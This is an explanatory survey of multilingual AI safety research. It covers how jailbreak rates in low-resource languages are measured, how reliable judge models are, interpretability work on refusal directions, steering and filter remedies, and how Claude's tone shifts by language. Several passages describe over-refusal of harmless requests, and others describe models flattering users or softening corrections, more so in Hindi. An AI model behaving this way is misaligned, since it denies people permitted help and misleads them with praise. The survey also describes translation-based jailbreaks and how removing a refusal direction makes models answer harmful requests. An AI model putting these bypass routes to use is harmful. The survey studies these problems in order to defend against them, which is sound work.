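In an invented example, two models receive 100 harmful requests, 60 blunt and 40 cleverly disguised, in English and in translation.

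| Requests | Model A: safe in English | Model A: of those, unsafe in translation | Model B: safe in English | Model B: of those, unsafe in translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 blunt | 60 | 6 | 60 | 12 |
| 40 disguised | 40 | 24 | 0 | – |
| All 100 | 100 | 30 | 60 | 12 |

If each model is scored on the requests it handled safely in English, A's bypass rate is 30% (30 of 100) and B's is 20% (12 of 60), so B looks better. The ranking reverses if both are scored only on the 60 requests that both handled safely in English, because A's rate falls to 10% while B's stays at 20%.

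On its own set, A does worse because that set includes 40 disguised requests that A passed in English. B failed all 40 in English, so its set excludes them. The shared set is a fairer basis for ranking the two models, but it doesn't show that A loses most of its protection against disguised requests in translation. A single bypass rate can't show both the ranking and this weakness, so a study that ranks models should report the results for both sets, along with the plain rates.

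### When better prompts raise the measured rate

Bad translation can also make a model look safer than it is. Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*, tested this in Afrikaans, Swahili, isiXhosa and isiZulu. They took English conversations that had led models to produce harmful text and translated them with Google Translate. They kept 55 conversations whose translations scored well above average on three quality measures, then sent them to seven models as fixed scripts. In a second experiment, native speakers corrected the opening message and continued the conversation, adapting to the model's replies.

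| Language | Harmful responses, fixed script (%) | Harmful responses, human tester (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 73 | 88 | +15 |
| Afrikaans | 69 | 89 | +20 |
| Swahili | 62 | 63 | +1 |
| isiZulu | 49 | 62 | +13 |
| isiXhosa | 46 | 58 | +12 |

Overall, the rate rose from 59.8% with fixed scripts to 75.8% with human testers. Marx and Dunaiski's figures only weakly support their conclusion that translation quality is the critical factor. Both averages include English, where the rate rose by 15 points although there was nothing to translate. The simple average for the four African languages rose less, by 11.5 points, from 56.6% to 68.1%. Most of the increase in every language may come from the human testers' ability to respond to what the model has just written.

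The two experiments also used different sets of models. The fixed-script percentages match an average over all seven models, whereas the human testers used only three, which did not include Claude 3.5 Haiku, the most resistant of the seven. Individual testers' rates also ranged from 29% to 79% in isiZulu, and Swahili had only one tester.

There is better evidence that translation hid some risk in isiXhosa and isiZulu. With fixed scripts, these languages had the lowest harmful response rates and more irrelevant or garbled answers. When Marx and Dunaiski sent single requests instead of conversations, the language clearly affected how often the models gave irrelevant or nonsensical answers, but had no statistically significant effect on how often they gave harmful ones. Some of the apparent safety in these two languages was therefore probably due to lost meaning. The size of that effect is unknown,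 and the 16-point overall rise is not an estimate of it.

### Translated, adapted and native prompts

A perfect translation can still make a poor test. An English request for a false excuse to avoid jury duty means little in Malaysia, which no longer has juries. An adapted version might replace jury duty with a witness summons. A native prompt would start from something Malay speakers wrote themselves, and might have nothing to do with courts.

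*LinguaSafe* (Ning, Gu and colleagues, 2025) combined all three kinds in a benchmark of 45,000 items in 12 languages. For the adapted items, software or a language model produced a first translation. A model then checked it for accuracy, cultural fit and preservation of the harmful intent, and rewrote weak translations before people reviewed the results. In random samples, plain translation by a language model had errors in 71% of Bengali items and 36% of Malay ones, compared with 12% and 3% after the whole process. Native speakers found problems in a similar share (11%) of the human translations in MultiJail, although the two checks may have used different standards.

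Ning and colleagues also cite earlier work in which models produced more toxic output in response to naturally occurring text than to translated text, which suggests that translated tests underestimate the risk. But posts on a Russian forum also differ in subject and tone from an English test set, so wording may not be the cause.

LinguaSafe's scores have the same problem. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's vulnerability score, where lower is better, was 5.9 in Thai, 14.0 in English and 26.6 in Malay. GPT-4o scored 16.2 in Czech and 30.5 in Hungarian. These may be real differences in safety, but the natively written prompts differ between languages, so some languages may have harder prompts. Zhang and colleagues note that only a fraction of LinguaSafe's prompts are natively written, and that those have no matching versions in other languages.

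Other benchmarks cover local harms, which makes their results less comparable. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) has 25 subcategories of harm for each country, based on local institutions, platforms and laws. *BabelSafe* (2026) takes its rules from 17 regional regulatory sources and treats Canadian French separately from French, which makes sense because places that share a language can have different laws. Lemofouet and colleagues cite evidence that safety systems miss culturally specific harm when a request combines several elements whose meaning changes in translation.

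Adapted prompts are usually the best compromise for measuring a gap between languages, provided that each has an English counterpart of similar severity. Native prompts are better for finding dangers that an English-speaking team wouldn't think of. Averaging the two kinds into one score makes it hard to tell whether a language scores worse because the model's protections are weaker in it or because the test was different.

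### How reliable judge models are outside English

A judge model can agree with people most of the time and still miss every harmful answer. If 90 of 100 answers are safe, a judge that labels everything safe agrees 90% of the time with a human who labels every answer correctly. Researchers therefore often use kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for a judge that labels everything safe.

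LLM judges are inconsistent across languages. Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested five models on five kinds of task in 25 languages and found an average kappa of about 0.3 between a judge's verdicts in different languages. Consistency was especially poor in low-resource languages, and neither larger models nor multilingual training reliably improved it. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review, reports a case in which judges agreed very little with humans in Marathi, Bengali and Punjabi. It also reports that judges agreed with people more when choosing between two answers than when scoring one answer alone, as they do in most safety tests.

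Deciding whether a model refused is easier than rating quality, and judges do it better. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the judge's kappa with two human evaluators was 0.80 to 0.83 across ten languages, including Bengali, where the review found problems. In *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026), which tested whether models would write misinformation, judges matched human labels of compliance or refusal more than 85% of the time in most languages, but less often in Igbo.

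How much training text a language has doesn't reliably predict where a judge will fail. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) describes a ten-language test led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute. Judges differed most from human experts in Telugu and Japanese, even though Japanese has a great deal of training text.

Scores also depend on what the judge is asked to assess. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges agreed fairly consistently on visible features, such as refusals of violent requests. They agreed much less on whether an answer was safe, and agreement on cultural sensitivity was particularly weak. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) cites a 28-language study in which judges struggled with subtle harms such as microaggressions.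 Evidence that a judge counts refusals reliably is therefore no evidence that it can score tone or insults, and a word list that works in English may completely miss insults in another language.

*AfriGuard* (2026) scored the same models' answers in ten African languages with two tools. The newer tool detected more refusals of unsafe requests than the older one, which detected few. This may be partly because the older tool cut off longer texts that the newer one could process.

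If native speakers have labelled enough answers in each language, a researcher can correct for the judge's mistakes with a formula also used for medical tests:

true rate = (measured rate − f) / (d − f)

f is the share of safe answers that the judge wrongly flags as unsafe, and d is the share of unsafe answers that it catches. Suppose that in English f is 1%, d is 95%, and the measured unsafe-response rate is 5.7%. The true rate is then (5.7 − 1) / (95 − 1), or 5%. If f is 6%, d is 90%, and the measured rate is 10.2% in Bengali, the true rate is (10.2 − 6) / (90 − 6), which is also 5%. The judge's errors account for the entire 4.5-point gap between the measured rates.

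The correction's reliability depends on the human check. People labelled 300 answers for Zhang and colleagues, only 30 per language, and native speakers were available for only some of the languages. A judge that is right on 27 of 30 answers could plausibly have a true accuracy anywhere from 74% to 97%.

### The minimum for a credible comparison

A comparison between English and one other language needs at least the following:

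1. The same harmful requests in both languages, translated or adapted by a native speaker. A second native speaker should confirm that each one still asks for something harmful. Any native prompts should have a separate score.
2. A matching set of harmless requests, to measure over-refusal.
3. A comprehension check, in which the model explains in English what each request is asking for.
4. Separate counts of refusals, harmful answers, harmless help and failures such as nonsense. *SomaliBench Eval*, for example, doesn't count unclear answers as refusals.
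5. Native speakers' labels for a few hundred answers in each language, including enough harmful ones to estimate how many the judge misses.
6. Several runs in both languages, so that ordinary variation in English isn't mistaken for an effect of translation.
7. A conditioning rule fixed in advance if the study ranks models, together with the ranking under at least one other reasonable rule.

The statistics should also account for each request appearing in both languages. SomaliBench Eval does this with McNemar's test, which uses only the requests that the model refused in one language but not the other. Suppose a model refuses 80 of 100 requests in both languages, 12 only in English, 3 only in Somali and 5 in neither. Its refusal rates are then 92% in English and 83% in Somali. If the 15 requests refused in only one language were equally likely to fall on either side, they would split at least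 as unevenly as 12 to 3 about 3.5% of the time. That is reasonable evidence of a gap, even though the two rates don't look very far apart.

A small laboratory could do all of this. With 300 harmful and 300 harmless requests, two languages and three runs, a study would produce 3,600 answers per model. The main expense is native speakers' time, which increases with each added language. A careful study of two languages can therefore provide better evidence about a particular gap than a survey of 79 languages.

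## Why does the same model refuse less in some languages, and what restores refusal?

When a careful comparison still shows a gap in refusals between two languages, the cause must lie in how the model processes the request and produces its answer. Researchers can look for the cause in open models, whose internal workings anyone can inspect. A language model processes text in a stack of layers, each of which produces a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. Most explanations of missing refusals come from comparing activations across languages.

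### How a refusal direction works

To find a refusal direction, researchers give a model a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones. They record the activations at one layer, usually at the end of the request, just before the answer begins. They then average each set and subtract:

refusal direction = average on harmful requests − average on harmless requests

Suppose a model had two activations instead of thousands, and they averaged (5, 6) on harmful requests and (1, 3) on harmless ones. The difference is (4, 3). Its length is √(4² + 3²) = 5, so dividing by 5 gives (0.8, 0.6), a direction of length 1.

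A request's projection is its position along this direction. For a request with activations (a, b), the projection is 0.8a + 0.6b. The average harmful request has a projection of 7.6 and the average harmless one 2.6. Suppose also that the model refuses whenever the projection is above 5.5. The last column of the table shows the effect of adding 1.5 times the direction to the activations, a technique called steering.

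| Request | Activations | Projection | Projection after steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to break into a car (English) | (5, 5) | 7.0, refused | 8.5, refused |
| How to break into a car (Swahili) | (3, 4) | 4.8, answered | 6.3, refused |
| How to bake bread (Swahili) | (1, 2) | 2.0, answered | 3.5, answered |
| How to kill a frozen computer process (Swahili) | (3, 3) | 4.2, answered | 5.7, refused |

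Steering restores the refusal in Swahili, but it also makes the model refuse the harmless question about a computer. Steering with a larger multiple would make the model refuse more harmful requests and more harmless ones. Real models have no single fixed threshold, but the trade-off is the same.

In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues showed that a single direction of this kind largely controls refusal in English. When they removed it from the activations, models answered harmful requests, and when they added it, models refused harmless ones. Later studies found that refusal in English involves several directions, but the first one accounts for most of the effect.

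### The same direction in 14 languages

In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether the English direction also controls refusal in other languages. They used Google Translate to translate English requests into 13 languages, creating PolyRefuse, a dataset with 572 harmful test requests per language.

Removing the English direction made models answer far more harmful requests in every language. Directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai requests worked about as well as the English one. Adding the English direction made models answer fewer harmful requests. With it added, Gemma-2-9B, a small open model from Google, answered none of them in most languages. The exception was Yoruba, where the share it answered fell only from about 58% to 28%.

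If the same direction controls refusal in all these languages, it is puzzling that models refuse less in some of them. Wang and colleagues' explanation is that models separate harmful from harmless requests less clearly outside English. They measured this with the silhouette score, which is close to 1 when two groups form tight, distant clusters and close to 0 when they overlap. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

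| | English | German | Chinese | Thai | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separation score | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Harmful requests answered (%) | 1.9 | 3.5 | 11.9 | 10.0 | 82.9 |

The model separates harmful from harmless requests best in English and answers the fewest harmful ones there, as the explanation predicts. But it answers 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German, even though it separates the two kinds better in Yoruba. The same mismatch occurs in Qwen2.5-7B. Wang and colleagues also found that the harmful requests a model answered lay between the harmless cluster and the refused requests. This could happen because the groups are poorly separated, or because they are well separated but the answered harmful requests fall short of the refusal threshold.

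### Does the model miss the harm or fail to act on it?

In the two-number example, suppose that harmful Swahili requests have projections between 2 and 5, and harmless ones between 1 and 5. No threshold could separate them, so the model would need to learn more about Swahili. Suppose instead that the harmful requests lie between 4 and 5 and the harmless ones between 1 and 3. The English threshold of 5.5 would still miss every harmful request, but a threshold of 3.5 would separate the two groups. In that case the model detects the harm, in the sense that its activations differ reliably between the groups, but it doesn't refuse.

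Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, argue for the second account. They extended PolyRefuse to 23 languages, grouped by their share of Common Crawl, and measured how often three small models refused.

| Harmful requests refused (%) | High-resource (10 languages) | Medium-resource (7) | Low-resource (6) |
|---|---|---|---|
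| Gemma-2-9B | 94.5 | 92.5 | 70.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5 | 69.8 | 32.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.6 | 74.4 | 28.8 |
| Average | 87.9 | 78.9 | 43.9 |

The drop in low-resource languages is unlikely to be a scoring error. Human annotators agreed with the judge model on 92.5% of 600 answers in those languages, and most of the judge's mistakes overstated refusal. But the judge counted garbled answers as non-refusals, so the 56% of answers not scored as refusals were not all harmful. Some results in better-resourced languages are less certain. Llama refused 57% of harmful requests in Japanese and 51% in Korean according to this judge, but about 95% in both according to another.

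Aziz and colleagues then computed one direction from the ten high-resource languages and projected requests in the other languages onto it. Their detection score is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request has a higher projection than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5. Most languages scored above 0.85, and even the lowest scores for low-resource languages were far above 0.5. Harmful requests in low-resource languages were still distinguishable from harmless ones, but they had lower projections than harmful requests in high-resource languages.

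If low projections cause the missing refusals, raising them should restore refusal. Aziz and colleagues tested this by adding between 0 and 3 times the direction to Qwen's activations, in steps of 0.25. Refusal recovered in the low-resource languages, but lower-resource groups needed larger multiples to reach their highest refusal rates.

This is good evidence that the models have some usable information about harm, but the detection test was fairly easy. PolyRefuse's harmless requests are ordinary instructions, so a model can often distinguish them from the harmful ones by topic alone. A request for help with a burglary is much easier to distinguish from a request for a recipe than from a question about protecting a house against burglars.

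### Tests with matched requests

A harder test pairs each harmful request with a harmless one worded almost identically. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Kompella and Mahajan, 2026) used this test on Sarvam-30B, an open model built for English and the major Indian languages. It computed a harm direction separately in English and five Indian languages, then compared the directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. In the middle layers, the similarity between English and the Indian languages was about 0.90, so the model represented harm in nearly the same way in all six languages.

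The signal was weaker in the Indian languages, though. The difference between the harmful and harmless averages had a length of 37.4 in English and 22 to 25 in the other languages. This matches the low projections that Aziz and colleagues found.

Kompella and Mahajan also found that the change in activations that produces a refusal happens in later layers and is almost unrelated to the harm direction. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, had already found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. Steering along the harmfulness direction makes a model treat a harmless request as harmful, while steering along the refusal direction tends to make it refuse without changing how it classifies the request. The distinction is easy to miss because researchers use the names inconsistently. Wang and colleagues call the difference between the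 two averages a refusal direction, while Aziz and colleagues use "harmfulness direction" for a difference computed in much the same way.

Sarvam-30B's design may help explain why it refuses less in some languages. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each piece of text through a few of its many specialized components, called experts. The overlap between the experts most associated with harm in English and in the Indian languages was 43% in the middle layers but only 3% in the last layer, about what chance would produce. A shared harm signal may therefore pass through different experts in each language before it produces a refusal, and those experts may work less well in Hindi than in English. Kompella and Mahajan propose this as a possible explanation but have not shown that it causes the gap.

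Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, applied matched pairs to more languages. They rewrote 385 harmful English requests as harmless ones with the same sentence structure, then machine-translated both sets into 17 other languages. For each language, they trained simple classifiers on a model's activations to tell the two sets apart. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Aya-Expanse-8B, a model designed to be multilingual.

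In languages with at least moderate resources, including Hindi, Turkish and Indonesian, the classifiers scored 0.85 or higher on the scale Aziz and colleagues used, even where the models often complied with harmful requests. In Yoruba and Zulu, the scores fell almost to chance in the later layers of all three models. Llama answered 100% of the harmful requests in Yoruba and 97% in Zulu.

Ifebi and colleagues' results therefore support both accounts, in different languages. The models seem to detect harm in Hindi but don't always refuse, whereas in Yoruba and Zulu they may not detect it reliably. Aziz and colleagues found a usable signal in Yoruba, but they compared harmful requests with ordinary instructions and measured the middle layers, where the signal may be stronger. Translation could also explain part of the disagreement. If Google Translate obscures the one phrase that makes a Zulu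 request harmful, the request becomes the same as its harmless counterpart, and no classifier could tell the two apart.

### Languages with very little text

Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in Wang and colleagues' original 14, so it was unclear whether Yoruba was unusual. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-14B with Belarusian, Tajik and Bashkir, a Turkic language spoken in Russia. In English, the model answered 4.9% of harmful requests and had a separation score of 0.36.

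| Language | Separation score | Harmful requests answered (%) | Answered after adding the English direction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belarusian | 0.17 | 24.7 | 1 |
| Tajik | 0.07 | 92.0 | 43 |
| Bashkir | 0.05 | 87.9 | 41 |

Here, poor separation and missing refusals do occur together. Yoruba also fits this pattern, with a separation score of 0.09, and the model answered 61.5% of harmful requests in it. Steering with the English direction restored refusal almost completely in Belarusian, but the model still answered more than 40% of harmful requests in Tajik and Bashkir.

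Removing the English refusal direction made the model answer at least 98% of harmful requests in all four languages, and removing the Belarusian one had nearly as large an effect. The Bashkir direction transferred much less well. When Ivanova removed it, the model answered only 6% of harmful English requests, barely more than before.

Removing the Tajik direction raised the share of harmful requests answered from 5% to 33% in English and from 25% to 72% in Belarusian. The Tajik direction is weaker than the English one, but it clearly affects refusal. Ivanova's conclusion that directions from languages with very little refusal don't reliably affect refusal in any language is therefore too strong for Tajik.

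Some of the apparent lack of transfer may come from comparing the languages at the wrong layer. Ivanova took the English direction from layer 30, but the Bashkir direction resembled it most at layers 35 to 40 and the Tajik direction at layers 20 to 25. The study also covers only one model, and Ivanova checked the machine translations using knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Persian, a check that is least reliable for Bashkir.

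The choice of layer may also affect the most pessimistic results, from Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*. They measured how much of the English refusal signal small models retained in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili:

retained share = (English direction · other direction) / (English direction · English direction)

The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. If the English direction is (4, 3) and the Twi direction is (1, −1), the share is (4 − 3) / 25, or 4%. The retained share was below 10% in most combinations of language and model, and it was often negative. Swahili in Llama was the exception at 27%.

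A negative share means that harmful requests have a lower projection than harmless ones on average. Llama's share for Amharic was −7%, which is hard to reconcile with Aziz and colleagues' finding that the direction from high-resource languages still detects harm in Amharic. Oppong and colleagues used layer 16 in every model for their main results, whereas Aziz and colleagues used layer 10 in Llama because removing the direction there reduced refusal most. Oppong and colleagues also analyzed activations without scoring any answers, so their figures don't show how much retained signal a model needs in order to refuse. One strength of their study is that native speakers corrected the translations.

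On current evidence, the better explanation for small models in languages they handle fairly well, such as Hindi, is that they recognize harmful requests but fail to refuse them. For Yoruba, Zulu, Tajik and Bashkir, weak detection of harm is probably a large part of the problem. None of these tests covers the leading commercial models, whose activations outside researchers can't inspect.

### How much the tuning data matters

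Developers rarely publish how much of their safety tuning data is in each language, so most studies use a language's share of web text as a substitute. The two shares are probably related, but they affect refusal differently. A model pretrained on too little Zulu text may not recognize a harmful request in Zulu, whereas a model with too little Hindi in its safety tuning may recognize a harmful request in Hindi but not refuse it.

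The same safety tuning can also work less well in some languages. *LSR* (2026), a safety test for West African languages, cites an earlier finding that reinforcement learning from human feedback reduced harmful output by about 45% in high-resource languages and only 20% in low-resource ones. More of this training may therefore widen the gap even as it makes the model safer in every language.

Adding some data in the weaker language helps. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) found that safety data in high-resource languages contains useful knowledge, but this knowledge doesn't transfer reliably unless training also includes the target language. Model size matters too. In Krasnodębska and colleagues' experiments with 12 European languages, the 70-billion-parameter Llama kept its safety behavior and answered in the right language with little loss of performance. Smaller models did worse, especially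 in the lower-resource languages, and may need a balanced mixture of languages and some translation.

If a model already detects harm, very little data in the target language can be enough. Aziz and colleagues built a gate, a classifier that decides from a model's activations whether a request is harmful. A threshold set using only high-resource languages often worked badly for low-resource ones, especially in Qwen and Llama. One to four harmful and one to four harmless examples in the target language were often enough to move the threshold into a useful range. Learning a new direction from so few examples usually worked less well than resetting the threshold. But resetting the threshold doesn't help a model recognize harm it has missed, so languages like Zulu may need much more data.

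### Training on more languages

The most direct remedy is to add safety data in the languages where refusal is weak. It is hard to get enough of this data without native speakers, because many models refuse to translate harmful requests. Neuwinger and colleagues automated the process by expanding 2,500 harmful English requests into variants in 44 languages and adding harmless requests with the same sentence structure. Training on this data made models more resistant to attacks and reduced over-refusal in multilingual tests.

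The training data needs harmless examples because a model trained only on refusals could learn to refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. But the harmless labels are less reliable. Human reviewers often disagreed with them, while agreeing with 91% of the harmful labels. If many of the harmless examples are actually borderline, training a model to answer them could weaken refusals it should keep. Neuwinger and colleagues also found that extra versions of the same request added less and less diversity, which limits the benefit of producing more.

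Other methods try to reduce the amount of new training data. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* trains only on requests, 2,800 in each of ten languages, and needs no answers from people or other models. *Who Bridges Safety?* targets training at the internal pathways that carry safety behavior between languages. In three lower-resource languages, the trained model refused harmful requests that the original had answered, without refusing too many harmless ones.

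All of these methods change the model's weights, so they risk the kind of loss in reasoning accuracy that Deng and colleagues saw in ChatGPT.

### Steering without retraining

Steering leaves the weights unchanged but requires access to the model's activations. Adding the refusal direction to every request would cause over-refusal, so Aziz and colleagues combined steering with their gate. The system adds the direction from the high-resource languages if the gate classifies a request as harmful, and otherwise removes it to make unnecessary refusals less likely. The table shows averages across six low-resource languages before and after gated steering, with the gate set using 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples per language.

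| Model | Harmful requests refused (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.3 → 90.8 | 10.1 → 11.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.8 → 62.7 | 13.5 → 20.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.5 → 48.0 | 5.9 → 6.5 |

On average, the models refused harmful requests 23 percentage points more often and harmless ones 3 points more often. Their scores on a multilingual knowledge test barely changed, and answers took at most about 2% longer. These are good results for 64 examples per language, although Llama still failed to refuse half of the harmful requests.

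The averages include some poor results. In Yoruba, Qwen refused 87% of harmful requests after steering, but it also refused 49% of harmless ones, up from 40%. Over-refusal was much worse with AdaSteer, an earlier steering method. In Amharic, AdaSteer raised Qwen's refusal of harmful requests from 4% to 72%, but the model then also refused 82% of harmless ones.

Steering helped Llama only with examples in the target language. Without them, it reduced the average gap between Llama's refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests from 26.6 to 19.0 points, so the model became worse at telling them apart. With the examples, the gap rose to 41.5 points. Gemma and Qwen improved even when the gate used only high-resource languages.

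The remaining failures also had different causes in Gemma and Qwen. In Gemma, the gate had classified as harmless 94% of the harmful requests that still got through. In Qwen, the gate had correctly flagged 68% of the harmful requests that got through, but the model still didn't refuse them after steering. A better gate would therefore help Gemma much more than Qwen.

Kompella and Mahajan got similar results with Sarvam-30B. Steering the model along the harm direction restored refusal for 65% (95% interval 50% to 78%) of the harmful requests it had previously answered in Indian languages, and caused it to refuse 4% of harmless ones. A random direction of the same size restored only about 13%, so the effect wasn't just due to disturbing the model.

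The steering worked only when it was reapplied for each new piece of text the model wrote. When it was applied only once, the effect faded within about two layers and was gone by the output. Weakening a late component that works against refusal restored 54% of missing refusals, with only one extra refusal among 35 harmless requests and a small loss of fluency. Strengthening the component that produces refusals damaged the model's writing much more.

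### Multilingual filters

A separate filter can block harmful requests or answers even if the model doesn't refuse. Its main weakness, like the model's, is that it tends not to cover the languages that need it most. PolyGuard, a filter that covers 17 languages, supports none of the six low-resource languages that Aziz and colleagues tested.

Their gate can also filter harmful requests, including ones from outside the data used to build it. They tested it on MultiJail and on IndoSafety, a benchmark of harmful requests in Indonesian and related languages. For Gemma, the best balanced accuracy (the average of the share of harmful requests flagged and the share of harmless ones let through) was 93% on MultiJail and 90% on IndoSafety. For Llama, the gate with the largest improvement reached only 77% and 71%.

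Developers may not need examples in every language. For Gemma, a gate calibrated with examples from one low-resource language worked almost as well in the other five, although accuracy dropped more for Qwen. But the harmless requests in all these tests were again ordinary instructions, so the accuracy figures don't measure how often the gate would block harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a Burmese speaker's question about how to kill a frozen computer process.

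## Does a model's tone toward people change with the language?

Refusals are a small part of what people see from a model. *Values in the Wild* (2025), a study of real conversations with Anthropic's model Claude, found that Claude strongly resisted the user in 3.0% of them, usually when the request was likely to break Anthropic's usage policy. In the other 97%, a change of language can affect whether the model flatters the user, corrects a mistake, or mentions a danger the user hasn't asked about.

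Suppose a shop owner asks for feedback on a business plan that depends on a loan she can't repay if sales are 10% below forecast. One reply starts with the loan, while another praises her ambition and the shop's location, then suggests near the end that she keep an eye on repayments. Neither reply would count as harmful in a safety test, but she is more likely to sign the loan after reading the second. Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, gives a similar example in which a Hindi speaker and a Russian speaker ask Claude to assess the same plan and could end up with different opinions of its quality.

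### How 339 values became four axes

The example illustrates a pattern that Anthropic found in 309,815 Claude.ai conversations, all involving a subjective task such as advice on a job offer. Anthropic split the sample equally across three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and the site's 20 most common languages, with about 5,000 conversations for each combination. The conversations came from two weeks in May 2026, according to The Decoder's news report on the study, *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*.

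A "value" here is a quality that a reply emphasizes, such as encouragement, accuracy or harm reduction. The researchers grouped similar values from the earlier study by hand, which reduced the list from 3,307 to 339. Sonnet 4.6 then marked each value as present or absent in every conversation and recorded the task, the topic and the values that the user expressed.

The study adjusted for task, topic and the user's own values because people may use Claude for different things in different languages. If Hindi speakers asked for comfort after a breakup more often than Russian speakers did, Claude would seem warmer in Hindi even if it treated the same request identically in both languages. With the adjustment, a warm reply counts for less in the kinds of conversation where warmth is usual.

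The last step was dimensionality reduction, which identifies values that tend to appear together. Warm replies are often encouraging too, and less often rigorous or accurate, so these values form an axis with warmth at one end and rigor at the other. The table illustrates this with four values and invented numbers for two replies to the shop owner. "Expected" is the share of similar conversations in which the value appears.

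| Value | Weight | Expected | Reply A | A minus expected | Reply B | B minus expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | +0.5 | 0.4 | 1 | +0.6 | 0 | −0.4 |
| Encouragement | +0.5 | 0.6 | 1 | +0.4 | 1 | +0.4 |
| Accuracy | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 1 | +0.5 |
| Rigor | −0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | 1 | +0.7 |

Multiplying each difference by its weight and adding the results gives reply A a score of 0.9, on the warm side, and reply B a score of −0.6, on the rigorous side. B is still encouraging, but its accuracy and rigor outweigh that. A language's position on the axis is the average score of all conversations in that language.

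The real calculation produced four axes, which together capture 15% of the variation left after the adjustments. If the 339 values were unrelated and varied equally, any four axes would capture only about 1%, so the pattern is real, but the four axes don't capture the other 85%. The ends of some axes are also not true opposites. The Decoder notes that depth and brevity could appear in the same conversation, as could candor and execution.

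### Where languages differ and where models differ

| Axis | Languages toward each end | Models toward each end |
|---|---|---|
| Deference / caution | Arabic / English | Sonnet 4.6 / Opus 4.7 |
| Warmth / rigor | Hindi and Arabic / English and Russian | Sonnet 4.6 / both Opus models |
| Depth / brevity | English / Arabic | Opus 4.7 / Sonnet 4.6 |
| Candor / execution | Dutch / Indonesian | Opus 4.7 / Opus 4.6 |

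Deference means accommodating what the user wants, and caution means guarding against possible harm. Candor means being open about uncertainty and mistakes, and execution means delivering a polished, confident answer. Claude used more polite language, more humor and more affirmation of people's ideas in Hindi and Arabic. In English and Russian, it more often challenged assumptions, corrected details and asked for evidence.

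The differences between models are small. On average, Opus 4.7 is 0.24 standard deviations toward caution and Sonnet 4.6 is 0.14 toward deference, a gap of 0.38. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen Opus 4.7 conversation would be more cautious than a randomly chosen Sonnet 4.6 one about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the models were identical. The largest gap on depth versus brevity is 0.37, and Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 are 0.27 apart on warmth versus rigor.

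Languages differ most on warmth versus rigor and on candor versus execution, so switching languages mainly changes how much Claude encourages or challenges people. They differ least on the other two axes, where the large gaps between Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 mainly affect how much Claude warns and explains. It is mildly reassuring that caution is fairly stable across languages, because it is the quality closest to safety in the usual sense. But the shop owner also needs someone to challenge her sales forecast, and Claude did less of that in Hindi.

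### What the adjustments may miss

Sonnet 4.6, one of the three models under study, also labelled the conversations. If it mislabelled ordinary Hindi courtesy as warmth, Claude would look warmer in Hindi even if its advice was just as critical. The researchers reviewed labels by hand and tested the labelling on 800 conversations translated into eight languages, but The Decoder reports that they couldn't rule out some remaining bias. Translated conversations are also an imperfect test, because they may lack the courtesies people use when writing directly in Hindi.

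Users may also differ in ways that the labels don't record. Requests labeled "feedback on a business plan" could come mostly from students in one language and from consultants in another, and Claude might reasonably encourage the students more. Anthropic lists age, profession and region among the possible influences it has yet to study. It also doesn't know which properties of its training data cause the differences, or how much of the variation is desirable.

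The study didn't measure any effect on users, though the Hindi speaker would plausibly think more highly of the business plan than the Russian speaker would.

### Unrequested corrections in five languages

An experiment can rule out differences between users by sending the same request in every language. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested seven models this way, none of them Claude, in English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba. It put false statements from an academic test into requests for help. For example, a student might write that, according to a textbook, Beijing is the capital of Japan, and ask for search terms to study the topic. The student hasn't asked whether the statement is true, so any correction is unprompted. Such a correction is a reasonable stand-in for an unprompted warning, although a false belief about geography is less dangerous than a bad loan.

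Five of the seven models gave the most praise in Hindi, which matches Anthropic's result. Differences between users can't explain this, because the requests were the same. A model also labelled these phrases, but its labels agreed with native speakers' about as well in Hindi (a kappa of 0.75) as in English (0.78), and praise was one of the easiest categories for it to recognize. The extra warmth in Hindi is therefore probably real and not unique to Claude.

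The models corrected the false statement in 65.3% of replies to these requests. In Hindi, Chinese and Yoruba, most of the corrections were indirect, such as calling the statement an oversimplification. *Pushback in a Haystack* cites a 2025 study in which models corrected false health claims more often in Hindi than in English, but a model could do that and still phrase its Hindi corrections more softly.

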